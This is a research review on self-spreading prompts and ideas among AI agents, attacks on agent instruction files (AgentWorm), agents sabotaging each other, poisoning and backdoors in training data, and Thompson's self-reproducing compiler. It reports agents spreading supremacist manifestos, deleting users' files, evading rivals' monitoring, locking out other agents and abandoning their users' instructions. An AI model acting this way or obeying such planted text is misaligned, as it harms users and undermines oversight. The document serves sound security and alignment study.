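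The researchers compared six models on one harmful idea and one harmless one.

| Model | AI supremacy | AI welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Qwen 3.5 32B | Spread | Spread |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Spread | Not recorded in memory files |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread |

More capable models may resist harmful ideas better, as the researchers suggest, but these models also differ in many other ways. The AI welfare result is harder to interpret, because an agent that writes thoughtfully about the topic may be following its own inclinations once someone raises it.

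In one run with Haiku, the agents planned a project to translate whale sounds and wrote code for it. An agent that had started without the idea sent the others a description of sperm whale clicks. The agents also wanted to contact whale researchers but had no email.

The harmful ideas led to worse behaviour. Gemini agents that had adopted AI supremacy stopped their assigned work and wrote manifestos into the shared folder. Some added lines to a file that runs whenever someone opens a command line there, and one wrote a script to insert the manifesto at the top of every file. In one of 20 runs, an agent also sent network requests for information about its host machine. Agents often discussed isolating or "purging" other agents that had not joined.

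Because the manifesto was in the project's files, other agents could have picked up the idea there. But the researchers did not measure how many did, and much of the spread came directly from the seeded agent's messages. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can persuade each other through messages than that ideas can spread through a repository.

### The effect of an intermediary

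In a second version of the experiment, the seeded agent could message only one other agent, which could message everyone else. Few agents then adopted the idea, because the middle agent usually didn't pass it on. In the runs where it did, the idea reached the others.

The drop may make the extra step look harder than it is. The researchers had evolved the prompts in teams where the seeded agent could reach everyone. That process rewarded prompts that persuaded listeners directly, and did little to reward prompts that produced ideas listeners would repeat.

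### Ten hops between sessions

To test longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues removed the shared project. Two agents, each on its own isolated computer, exchanged messages for ten turns. Then the harness wiped their contexts but kept their files, including MEMORY.md and SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character and goals. The harness loads SOUL.md into the system prompt at the start of each session, and the agent can rewrite it. The design imitates OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the attackers installed through Cline.

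The first agent had the idea in its SOUL.md and talked to a batch of new agents, one per session. A new agent counted as infected if a judge model found that its files now contained the idea and would probably make it pass the idea on. The infected agents then restarted without any memory of the conversation and talked to the next batch. Every batch was the same size, so the number of sessions didn't grow at every hop. If two of ten agents became infected, each of them talked to five of the next ten.

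In this experiment, the idea reached new agents through messages, not files, and files preserved it for each agent's next session. A committed AGENTS.md could both spread and preserve an idea, since other people's agents load the file too, but neither experiment tested that route separately.

The prompts from the coding project did poorly here. Two of the six, for AI supremacy and German supremacy, failed to infect even the first new agent, and the whale prompt lasted only a few hops. The other three survived all ten hops, but the last agents showed little sign of the original beliefs. The researchers tested for these beliefs by asking questions such as how to shut down an old group of AI agents, and scoring how much of the ideology appeared in the answers.

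The researchers then evolved new prompts on two-hop chains, selecting those that both spread and preserved the belief. Some of these kept the ideology mostly intact for ten hops. Many others did well over two hops but lost it later, though they kept infecting new agents at the same rate. No harmful ideology spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

### How an idea changes on the way

One idea urged agents to value American dominance, starting from the claim that they depended on American technology. After several hops, agents were telling each other that they depended on the Linux operating system and a common type of processor. Agents passing on an idea about AI rights dropped the rights and kept only a custom of recording that they had met. The instructions to repeat the ideas survived without the content the researchers cared about.

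One cause is that each agent retold the idea in its own words, usually in a shorter and often milder form that agents found easier to accept. The other is that many agents, especially Haiku, were reluctant to overwrite the text already in SOUL.md, so the idea merged with OpenClaw's standard advice to be helpful and resourceful.

The most durable prompts told agents to copy the text word for word instead of retelling it. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its SOUL.md with the copy when asked, while Haiku tended to save the text in separate files.

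Copying word for word did not stop all change. In a separate test over 20 hops, all four prompts that asked agents to carry out an action survived, but two of them accumulated changes. Some versions named the agent that had introduced the text, which made it look more legitimate. Others softened an order to act immediately. In tests against the originals, some of the surviving changed versions infected more agents. Nobody designed these improvements, which arose because versions that failed to spread dropped out of the chain.

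This test was artificial because the researchers deleted every file except SOUL.md between hops to make the changes easy to track. In a repository, Git would keep the old versions, and a maintainer could restore one.

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tried to spread a concept between agents without explicit persuasion. They biased one agent with text that had no apparent connection to the concept. The bias weakened but did not disappear as it passed through a network of six agents, although a person reading the messages would have found no objectionable idea in them.

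### Instructions to carry out an action

The four action prompts made agents do something on the computer and then pass on the instructions. One made them create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency, another made them delete files from the user's home folder, and a third made them run an installation script from an unknown source. The fourth made them change how Git worked on their computer so that it silently marked the files in every commit as managed by an agent.

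All four action prompts spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, at rates that stayed roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop. Haiku had refused every harmful ideology, yet it deleted files when the prompt described this as cleaning up after a previous user. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action prompts as Haiku. A model that rejects an openly extreme idea may still follow a dull instruction that seems useful, as Codex did with the long engineering guidelines in the Downloads folder.

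The other results were more encouraging. A prompt to steal secrets never spread among Haiku agents, though it had some success with Gemini 3 Flash. Many agents that accepted the installation prompt inspected the script before running it, so fewer carried out the action than accepted the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the instructions were already in its own SOUL.md, it refused to follow them, removed them, and warned the other agent.

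The Git prompt is the most relevant to repositories because its effect would reach everyone who downloaded the marked files. In the 20-hop test, most of its surviving copies were identical to the original, but the mark carries no instruction, so reading a marked file would not infect a later agent. The false label could still mislead people who count agents' work or decide how much to trust a file by who wrote it. The experiments did not cover how other agents would interpret the label.

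The place where an agent saved the text made a large difference to whether it passed the text on.

| Where the agent had the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent with the text in SOUL.md received it automatically in its next session. An agent that had saved the text elsewhere had to find it and treat it as important, and most of these agents did not try to pass it on. If repositories work the same way, an instruction in AGENTS.md should influence later agents far more often than the same instruction in an ordinary document. But agents can't usually edit a system prompt, and CLAUDE.md reaches the model as a user message, so the comparison is inexact.

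### What made agents resist

Harmful content spread less well than harmless content, though the effect depended heavily on the model and on how the prompt justified the action. Agents with coding tasks spread the action prompts less than idle ones, mainly because an infected agent found its unfinished work and failed to mention the instructions. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were the easiest to infect. Giving an agent a strong personality did not make it more resistant, and one that spoke like a pirate accepted the instructions in character.

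Having a task protected agents less in the six-agent team than in the chain. Agents in the team abandoned their work to follow the seeded agent's ideas. One difference is that the seeded agent could keep sending messages until the end, while in the chain each infected agent had to remember to start the conversation itself.

The most effective protection by far was a paragraph added to the new agent's SOUL.md, which warned that some agents carried self-spreading goals and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. With this paragraph, none of the action prompts spread. Many of the protected agents also persuaded the infected agent to clean its own SOUL.md, so a correction can travel by the same route as the original instruction.

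The researchers then tried to evolve prompts that would beat the warning. Over 15 rounds, they tested more than 150 prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got past the first hop. The best one infected the first agent about 5% of the time.

They explain that agents stop passing a prompt on unless it openly asks to be repeated, and the warning describes exactly that request. This suggests that the warning would not protect the agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment from copying a missing bounds check, which contains no request. The mistaken instruction to skip the migration tests doesn't ask to be repeated either.

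### How far the results apply

The experiments show that people can construct ideas that spread between agents, but they don't show that such ideas often arise by accident. Every prompt was selected for how well it spread, mostly on two models that now have successors. Agents in the chain started up with little to do and another agent waiting to talk to them, and they could rewrite part of their own system prompt. All four researchers are connected with Anthropic, which makes some of the models they compared, although the mixed results for Haiku don't suggest that they favoured its products.

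The prompts also had an odd style, with many references to nodes, resonance and surviving memory loss. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 99% of the successful prompts, but also in 96% of newly written ones, so they seem to come from the model that wrote the prompts. Removing such language made harmful ideologies less infectious on average but had little effect on how infectious most of the action prompts were. A filter for strange language would therefore miss some of the more practical dangers.

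To see whether this happens outside experiments, the researchers searched posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, up to 18 March 2026. After removing one spam campaign, they had about 700,000 posts. They used keyword searches and a model to narrow these to about 2,000 apparent attempts to spread an idea, from about 400 accounts.

None of the cases showed convincing spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent one, seven accounts posted at the same regular intervals, and other agents' posts stopped soon after theirs did. A few agents had followed the original request, but the researchers found no sign that those agents had persuaded others.

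In a local imitation of Moltbook, the researchers also failed to evolve an action prompt that reached a second agent through posts alone. Other posts distracted the agents, and infected agents diluted the instructions when they reposted them. Spread improved only when a script rewrote the agent's SOUL.md directly, so that the change no longer depended on the model's wording. An infected Gemini 3 Flash agent's post then infected the next agent about 60% of the time.

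Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that attackers currently have little reason to use mind viruses. An attacker who controls one agent in a coding team can often reach the whole machine, and one who wants to fill a social network with a message can post it many times. The incentive would be greater in a company where agents have different permissions and only some can receive messages from outside. An idea might then have to pass through several agents to reach one with access to something valuable.

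### An attack on an agent's own instruction file

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct attack on OpenClaw itself. An earlier version of the paper called it ClawWorm. Each OpenClaw agent has a private folder with a SOUL.md and an AGENTS.md. This AGENTS.md contains the agent's own operating rules rather than guidance for a software project, but the harness loads it at the start of every session in much the same way.

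The attack text persuades an agent to add instructions to its AGENTS.md. In later sessions, the agent carries them out and sends them to other agents in the group chats it joins. The researchers ran 2,250 trials, combining three harmful actions and five models with three ways of delivering the text: a message, a link to a web page, and a skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace.

In 63% of trials, the attack achieved all three goals: saving the text, running the command and passing the text on. Success ranged from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Skills were the most effective route, with an 82% success rate across all models. Repeated attempts raised the success rate against DeepSeek V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

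Once the text was in AGENTS.md, agents did not remove it. It was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Kimi K2.5 often refused to run the command when a new session began, but still passed the instructions on. Anyone watching only for harmful commands would not notice that such an agent was spreading them.

Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains for up to five hops. Directly sent text weakened as agents reworded it, so that an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague and specific steps became vague. With this method, 74% of hops succeeded and a chain lasted 3.0 hops on average. The figures were 86% and 4.1 for links, and 96% and 4.8 for skills, which delivered an unchanged file. Like the results for word-for-word prompts in *Mind Viruses*, these results suggest that a message travels further when a model doesn't have to rewrite it. Git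 copies files exactly, so an instruction in a repository would not weaken in this way unless an agent edited it.

Written warnings worked less well here. The strongest one told agents never to change their own files because of a message, web page or skill, and it lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. One reason may be that the test did not include Haiku. Another may be that once an agent had saved the attack, it was in the same file as the warning. The researchers found that agents often gave the two equal authority and followed the one with more concrete steps. The test was also small, with 20 trials for each combination of route and warning.

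OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely, because anything the agent wrote disappeared at the end of the session and AGENTS.md never changed. None of the 82 readable configuration files the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on. A coding agent can't use the same approach unchanged, since its work has to reach the repository. A harness could instead make instruction files read-only or ask a person to approve changes to them separately from the code.

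Zhang and colleagues simulated the chats between agents on one computer. They acknowledge that real channels carry more traffic and include people who might notice a strange request, so the attack would probably spread more slowly outside the test.

### Sabotage without a planted message

Agents can also harm each other's work when nobody has planted anything. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model, each running in Claude Code on its own virtual machine, had to convert an application's Python backend, each to a different language. The application was on a fourth machine that all three could reach, and none of the agents knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

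The agents soon found that something was undoing their work. All the models tended to assume that the others were sabotaging them deliberately, and to sabotage them in return. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly stopped competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Opus 4.6, for example, planned to make its Rust version report itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

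An episode could end with one agent locking the others out, all but one giving up, or the agents agreeing to a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos models were better at reaching agreement, but they often locked out their rivals first, then reversed the lockout and negotiated.

Agents used the repository to make peace. They wrote commit messages and Markdown files that apologised, explained their conflicting tasks and proposed a truce. Many then removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide. Agents' habit of reading what others have left in a project exposes them to planted instructions, but it also let these agents discover that their rivals were not hostile.

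The agents sometimes reached a truce that their users did not want. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The users had given the agents incompatible tasks and should have resolved the conflict, but the agents resolved it themselves.

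Anthropic designed the tasks so that at most one agent could succeed, and it gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. A project that uses branches and pull requests would give agents fewer ways to interfere with each other, though they could still revert each other's changes. The test used only copies of Claude, so it provides little evidence about conflicts between agents from different companies.

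Copies of one model can also make the same choice independently, which makes it hard to tell whether an idea spread between them. In a different Anthropic test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their Git branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anyone who found that name across a set of repositories might conclude that the agents had copied it from each other. To test whether a text influenced the agents, a researcher would need to run the same agents without it.

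## Public code written by agents as training data

In the cases so far, an agent had to read a text or a function before acting on it. But code can also influence agents that never open the repository, because companies train new models on public code, and agents now write some of it.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, including source code. In fine-tuning, a developer trains that model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Ordinary public code enters mainly through pretraining. Most experiments on harmful training data use fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to public code.

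An agent may write a C function without a bounds check, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the OpenSC task. This flaw can affect a later model only if it gets through review, an automatic crawl of public files collects the code, the code remains after the dataset is cleaned, and the model learns the flaw.

### From the commit to the training set

A reviewer or security scanner can catch a flaw in a function written by an agent before the project merges the function, and a developer can fix it later. Until then, forks copy the flaw exactly, and agents that use the function as an example may repeat it elsewhere in the project. Agents in other projects may write the same flaw because they run on the same model. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects and suggests that shared models spread it. A popular tutorial could also have spread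 it, though, and the paper's method of recognising machine-written code makes many mistakes.

The crawl leaves out private code, and some datasets exclude code because of its licence. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) examines the Stack v2, a large public dataset for training code models. The dataset is meant to include only code with a permissive licence or no licence, and developers can opt out. The full edition of the Stack v2 has about 583 million distinct file versions, while World of Code, an archive of most public Git history, has more than 26 billion, so a given flawed file may never reach the dataset.

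If a training dataset includes code written by an agent, a later fix in the repository doesn't change the copy in the dataset. Jahanshahi and Mockus used World of Code to look for newer versions of the files in the Stack v2. At least one project had a newer version of 17.3% of the files, and about 17% of those had received a bug fix, judging by words such as "fix" or "error" in the commit messages. The median update dated from June 2020, years before the dataset appeared in 2024. Old versions survive partly because developers copy files between projects and then fix only one of the copies.

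Dataset builders also remove duplicates, so a flawed file that appears in a thousand projects may be reduced to one example. Deduplication should work less well for flaws that agents copy, because an agent usually adapts the names and data types to the new project. Two functions can then lack the same check without looking like duplicates.

The smallest edition of the Stack v2, which is deduplicated and further filtered, has about 87 million file versions. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 19,944 of them, about one in 4,400, had a newer version that fixed a publicly catalogued vulnerability. Their search missed any fix whose commit message didn't give the catalogue number, and searches of this kind can't find undiscovered vulnerabilities.

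The researchers propose replacing each old file with its latest version. That would remove the OpenSC flaw if someone had repaired it in any public project. It would not change the 58% of files that nobody had edited since creating them. They expect better training data to produce safer code, but they did not train a model to test this.

### How much public code machines write

As models write more code, more of their mistakes can enter training datasets. Researchers estimate how much code models write by classifying the code or by counting the marks that agents leave.

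Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise machine-written Python functions. Most of their human examples dated from 2018, before capable code models existed. To make matching machine examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description, so the classifier had to separate functions that did similar jobs. In tests, it rated a randomly chosen machine-written function as more likely to be machine-written than a randomly chosen human one about 96% of the time.

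Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of new or substantially changed Python functions by US contributors in December 2024, with estimates for other countries ranging from 24.3% in Germany to 11.7% in China. The version published in *Science* (2026) puts the US figure at 29%. That article calls the figure current, but *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, a page from the researchers' institute, Complexity Science Hub, dates it to the end of 2024. The estimate includes suggestions from code editors and text pasted from chatbots as well as agents' work, and it predates most of today's coding agents.

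Classifiers that detect machine-written code are hard to check on real projects because researchers have no human-labelled examples to compare the results with, according to *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026). The classifier by Daniotti and colleagues appears to raise few false alarms, since its estimate of machine-written code in the US was about zero for 2020, before GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT existed.

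Wang and colleagues report higher shares than Daniotti and colleagues for some languages. In the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, their detector labelled from 25.4% of files in Java to 45.4% in TypeScript as machine-written. The detector was right 71.8% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of human and machine files, and its published error rates imply that it labels about 29% of human files as machine-written. If it makes errors at the same rate in real projects, the Java result is what we would expect with no machine-written files, and the true TypeScript share is closer to 39%.

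Counting marks avoids most false alarms but misses unmarked work. Three recent counts cover different parts of public GitHub. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined commits to 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests to 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), by Amplifying, a company that tracks coding agents, sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests.

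| Source | What it counted | Share with an AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* | Commits | 0.48% in August 2025, 5.32% in July 2026 |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | Pull requests | 3.0% in late 2025, 16.8% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Amplifying | Pull requests | 17.8% in late November 2026 |

All three figures are minimums, and they depend heavily on which projects are counted. In the critical packages, ten repositories accounted for 40.8% of the marked commits, while the median active repository had none. Amplifying's own figures don't agree well either. The same report gives 30.1% for pull requests in 32 programming languages in October, and Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* warns that its large estimates can vary by 30 to 40% between runs.

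Counts of agent-written code also depend on the search method. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several kinds of marks and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025. A search for the agent's own account, which many studies rely on, found only 28,154 of them. Studies of pull requests and studies of commits also tend to find different agents, because Codex leaves its marks mainly on pull requests and Claude Code mainly on commits.

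Agents' share of commits or pull requests is probably smaller than their share of code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Much?* that commits made with an agent's help were larger than those made by people alone. In the AI organisations' repositories, marked pull requests made up 16.8% of those submitted in the second quarter of 2026 but contained 22.5% of the submitted lines.

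The evidence therefore suggests that models write a large and growing share of new public code, perhaps a third or more in some languages, but nobody has a reliable figure for all public code. Their share of a training set would normally be lower, because the set also contains code from earlier years. Most machine-written code may be free of obvious flaws. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined public files whose comments credited an AI tool and found no identifiable vulnerability of a known type in 87.9% of the code. The files date from February 2024 or earlier, and most credited ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to today's agents.

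### Planted documents in pretraining

A few bad examples would matter little if a model learned a flaw only when a large percentage of its data contained it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a related assumption about deliberate attacks. Earlier researchers had supposed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

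Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more data. They mixed in documents designed to teach a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. About 250 of these documents were enough to teach the backdoor across the range of model sizes.

If each poisoned document had 1,000 tokens, 250 of them would make up about 0.004% of the smallest dataset and 0.0001% of the largest. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest dataset would have to plant 260,000 documents. An attacker who needed only 250 could easily have agents write them and publish them on GitHub. Deduplication would help if the documents were nearly identical, but the attacker could have a model reword each one.

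In smaller experiments, the researchers varied the proportion of poisoned data and where it appeared during training. When they fine-tuned models, they also found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than the percentage. The largest model they pretrained had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

An ordinary flaw is harder for a model to learn than a backdoor. An attacker can choose a trigger that rarely appears in clean data, so few other examples contradict the backdoor. But a model that sees functions without a bounds check also sees many similar functions with one, in the same circumstances, and may follow the more common pattern. For accidental flaws, the percentage of flawed examples in the training data may therefore still matter.

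*Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2023) reports that models started writing vulnerable code when less than 3% of their training data contained planted vulnerabilities. These were small models that translated descriptions into code, and the vulnerabilities were chosen for the attack. The result shows that a model can learn flaws from a small minority of examples, but not how often a modern model would pick up an accidental one.

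### Hidden traits in a model's output

Filtering can remove a flaw only if something in the data reveals it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their method. A prompt gave a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and the teacher continued sequences of numbers. The researchers fine-tuned a student model on those numbers, and the student sometimes chose cats when asked about its favourite animal.

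Cloud and colleagues found the effect with GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model, and other researchers found it with a small Gemma model. It also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

That condition limits what public code could transmit. A company that pretrains a new model on code from many agents would be unlikely to meet it. A company that fine-tunes its base model on the work of an agent built from the same base comes closer, especially if it mistakes that agent's commits for human work. Even that case differs from the experiments, which used data from a single teacher with a deliberately strong trait, while a crawl mixes the output of many models and people.

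The effect may also depend on the student's training method. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources, trains small additions to the model instead of changing all its parameters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that LoRA causes the effect. If so, there is little reason to expect subliminal learning in ordinary pretraining, which doesn't use LoRA. The argument is harder to check for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and the 2026 study focuses on models whose parameters are public.

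### Insecure code and broader behaviour

Training on insecure code might also affect a model's behavior outside programming. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples in which the assistant answered with vulnerable code. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model built for coding.

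According to the same summary, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. This suggests that vulnerable code alone did not cause the wider change. The model may have learned something about the intentions of an assistant that gives people insecure code without a good reason.

Public repositories are very different from the dataset Betley and colleagues built, which repeatedly paired a request with a harmful answer. Pretraining mixes flawed functions with sound code, documentation and ordinary text, and a missing bounds check in a merged file usually looks like a mistake, not an attempt to harm someone. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on agents' completed tasks, including many insecure ones. That company could check each task with security tools before training, and it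 would have far less data to check than a crawl of GitHub.

Later fine-tuning may not remove a flaw that a model has learned. Jahanshahi and Mockus cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which models had learned to insert vulnerabilities and further fine-tuning rarely stopped them. Hubinger and colleagues trained this behaviour on purpose, so an accidental habit may be easier to correct.

### The dispute over model collapse

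Researchers had already worried that training models on each other's output would cause a general loss of quality. Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which each model trains on data generated by the previous one, and successive models gradually lose information about the real world. For example, a rare but correct way to handle an error might appear less often in each generation's output until models stopped producing it.

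Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), questioned the earlier assumption that each generation's synthetic data replaces the data before it. In reality, old human writing doesn't disappear when a model publishes something new.

In a simple mathematical model, when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the error on new examples grew with the number of generations at a rate set by σ²*d* ÷ (*T* − *d* − 1), where *T* is the number of training examples, *d* is the number of quantities the model must learn, and σ² measures the noise in the data. The error therefore grows faster with noisier data and more slowly with more examples. When each generation instead trained on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far, the error soon levelled off.

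Their result addresses the strongest version of the worry, that models will collapse. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises later work showing that a model trained on accumulated data can avoid collapse and still do worse than one trained only on real data. Other researchers found that models avoid collapse if the proportion of synthetic data is small, even when only the latest model supplies that data.

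Public code accumulates much as Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume, since old repositories stay online. Tests also keep some bad output out of the training data, because projects tend to reject code that fails. A particular flaw could still spread. For example, a model could become better at programming overall but omit one kind of bounds check more often, and a project's usual tests might not reveal it.

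### One flaw over three generations

A small calculation with assumed numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the public code available for training contains 1,000 functions that need a certain bounds check, and 50 of them (5%) lack it. The number of functions that need the check doubles between one model and the next. People write half of the new ones and omit the check 5% of the time. Agents using the latest model write the other half and omit the check at twice the rate in their training data.

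The first model learns from 1,000 functions, of which 50 (5%) are flawed, so it omits the check 10% of the time. Of the next 1,000 functions, people write 500 with 25 flaws, and agents write 500 with 50 flaws. The second model learns from all 2,000 functions, of which 125 (6.25%) are flawed, so it omits the check 12.5% of the time. The third model learns from 4,000 functions, of which 300 (7.5%) are flawed.

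Now suppose that a filter removes half of the flawed functions and none of the sound ones before each training run. The removed functions remain in public code, but the model is not trained on them.

| Model | Flawed share of training data, no filter | Model omits the check | Flawed share of training data, with filter | Model omits the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0% | 10.0% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
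| Second | 6.3% | 12.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Third | 7.5% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 5.2% |

The filter stops nearly all the growth even though it misses half the flaws, because halving the examples roughly cancels the model's tendency to double them. Removing half of the flaws would be harder in practice, since a search for known vulnerabilities would miss most of those that nobody has reported.

The most important assumption is how strongly the model amplifies the flaw in its training data. We define *k* as the rate at which the model omits the check divided by the flawed share of its training data. Without a filter, each new flawed share is (0.5 + 0.25*k*) times the old one, plus 1.25 percentage points. With *k* = 1, the model omits the check as often as its training data does, and the share stays at 5%. With *k* = 0.5, perhaps because the company trains the model to write secure code, the share falls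 to about 4% by the third model.

With *k* = 1.5, the share rises but levels off at 10%. At *k* = 2, the value in the table, it rises by the same amount each time. Above 2, the rise accelerates until the model omits the check nearly every time. This threshold is 1 divided by the fraction of new code that agents write, so if agents wrote 80% of the new functions instead of half, the rise would accelerate at any *k* above 1.25. None of the experiments on training data measured *k* for an ordinary flaw in public code.

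## Thompson's self-reproducing compiler

A model can retain a flaw it learned from public code even after the code is fixed. Decades ago, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in compilers, the programs that translate human-readable source code into executable files of machine instructions. He showed that a compiler's executable could contain a backdoor that appeared nowhere in its source code, and could put that backdoor into every new version of the compiler.

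Thompson described the attack in October 1983, when he accepted the Turing Award. In the published lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he credited the idea to an Air Force review of the Multics operating system. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Wheeler identifies the review as a 1974 report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. Thompson built up to the attack in three stages.

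### A program that prints itself

The first stage is the puzzle of writing a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source code. A program can print a sentence by containing it in quotation marks, but it can't contain its whole source this way, because the quoted copy would have to include itself, and so on without end.

The solution is to store the program's text once, with a gap where the stored text itself belongs. The program prints the stored text and fills the gap with a quoted copy of it. Thompson points out that such a program can easily be written by another program and can carry any amount of extra code, which it reproduces along with itself. He needs both properties later.

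### A number that is no longer in the source

The C compiler was written in C, so each version translated the source of the next. In C, the characters `\n` stand for a new line, which the computer stores as the number 10. The compiler's source in effect tells it to replace `\n` with `\n`, without mentioning 10. This circular definition works because the executable that translates the source already contains the number.

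Thompson shows how a compiler's executable can keep a number that its source no longer contains. His example is `\v`, the vertical tab, which is character number 11. A programmer first writes 11 in the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the new executable. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v` and compile again. Every later compiler built from that source will still convert `\v` correctly.

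### The backdoor

The third stage hides an attack in the same way. Thompson changed the compiler to recognise the source code of login, the Unix program that checks passwords. When it compiled login, it added a second password, known to Thompson, that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source at this point could have spotted the change.

He then added code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the new executable. The inserted code had to contain its own text, so it used the same method as the program that prints itself. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

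A suspicious administrator who inspects the source code would find only the normal password check in login and no mention of login in the compiler. But if the administrator recompiles the compiler from this clean source, the only compiler available to do it is the altered executable, which puts both changes back. When the administrator then recompiles login, the second password works again. The source no longer describes the programs that the computer runs.

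The evidence is still in the executable's machine instructions, which few people read. According to Wheeler, Thompson's demonstration also altered the disassembler, the tool that displays those instructions in readable form.

### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson kept the code, and in 2023 the programmer Russ Cox asked him for it. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) describes how Cox ran it in a simulation of 1970s Unix. The attack consisted of 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, both dated June 1975. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the altered one 12,918. When Cox compiled the clean source with the altered compiler, the result was again 12,918 bytes long.

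Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy the altered compiler. A bug in that version added a byte to the hidden text every time the compiler compiled itself. The group noticed the compiler growing and changed things until the hidden text stopped being copied, but Thompson isn't sure whether they ever understood what they had found. Wheeler had written that nobody detected the attack, but he corrects this in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

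The attack was also fragile because it recognised its targets by searching for particular lines. A programmer who happened to rewrite one of those lines in the compiler could have ended the copying without knowing it. An attacker can make this less likely by searching for several different lines.

### Infected build tools

In 2009, antivirus companies found Induc, a virus that spread through Delphi, a programming language with its own development tools. iTnews' *Virus discovered deep in Delphi programming language* reports that when an infected program ran, it looked for Delphi on the computer, added the virus's code to the source of a standard library, and compiled that library, so every program the developer built afterwards contained the virus. According to Softpedia's *The first virus that infects a programming language*, Induc affected Delphi versions 4 to 7 and deleted the altered source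 file after compiling it.

The infected programs could infect the copy of Delphi of the next developer who ran them. Sophos, a security company, received more than 3,000 different infected programs, and eWeek's *Security Researchers Find Virus Targeting Delphi Programs* names several popular ones. The first version did nothing except spread. Virus Bulletin's *Win32/Induc.C* (2011) finds signs that Thompson's lecture influenced the virus, and reports that new versions appeared from July 2011. As with Thompson's login program, a developer who read the source of an infected program would have found nothing wrong. But Induc kept a backup of the library it altered, so restoring the original file would have cleaned that copy of Delphi.

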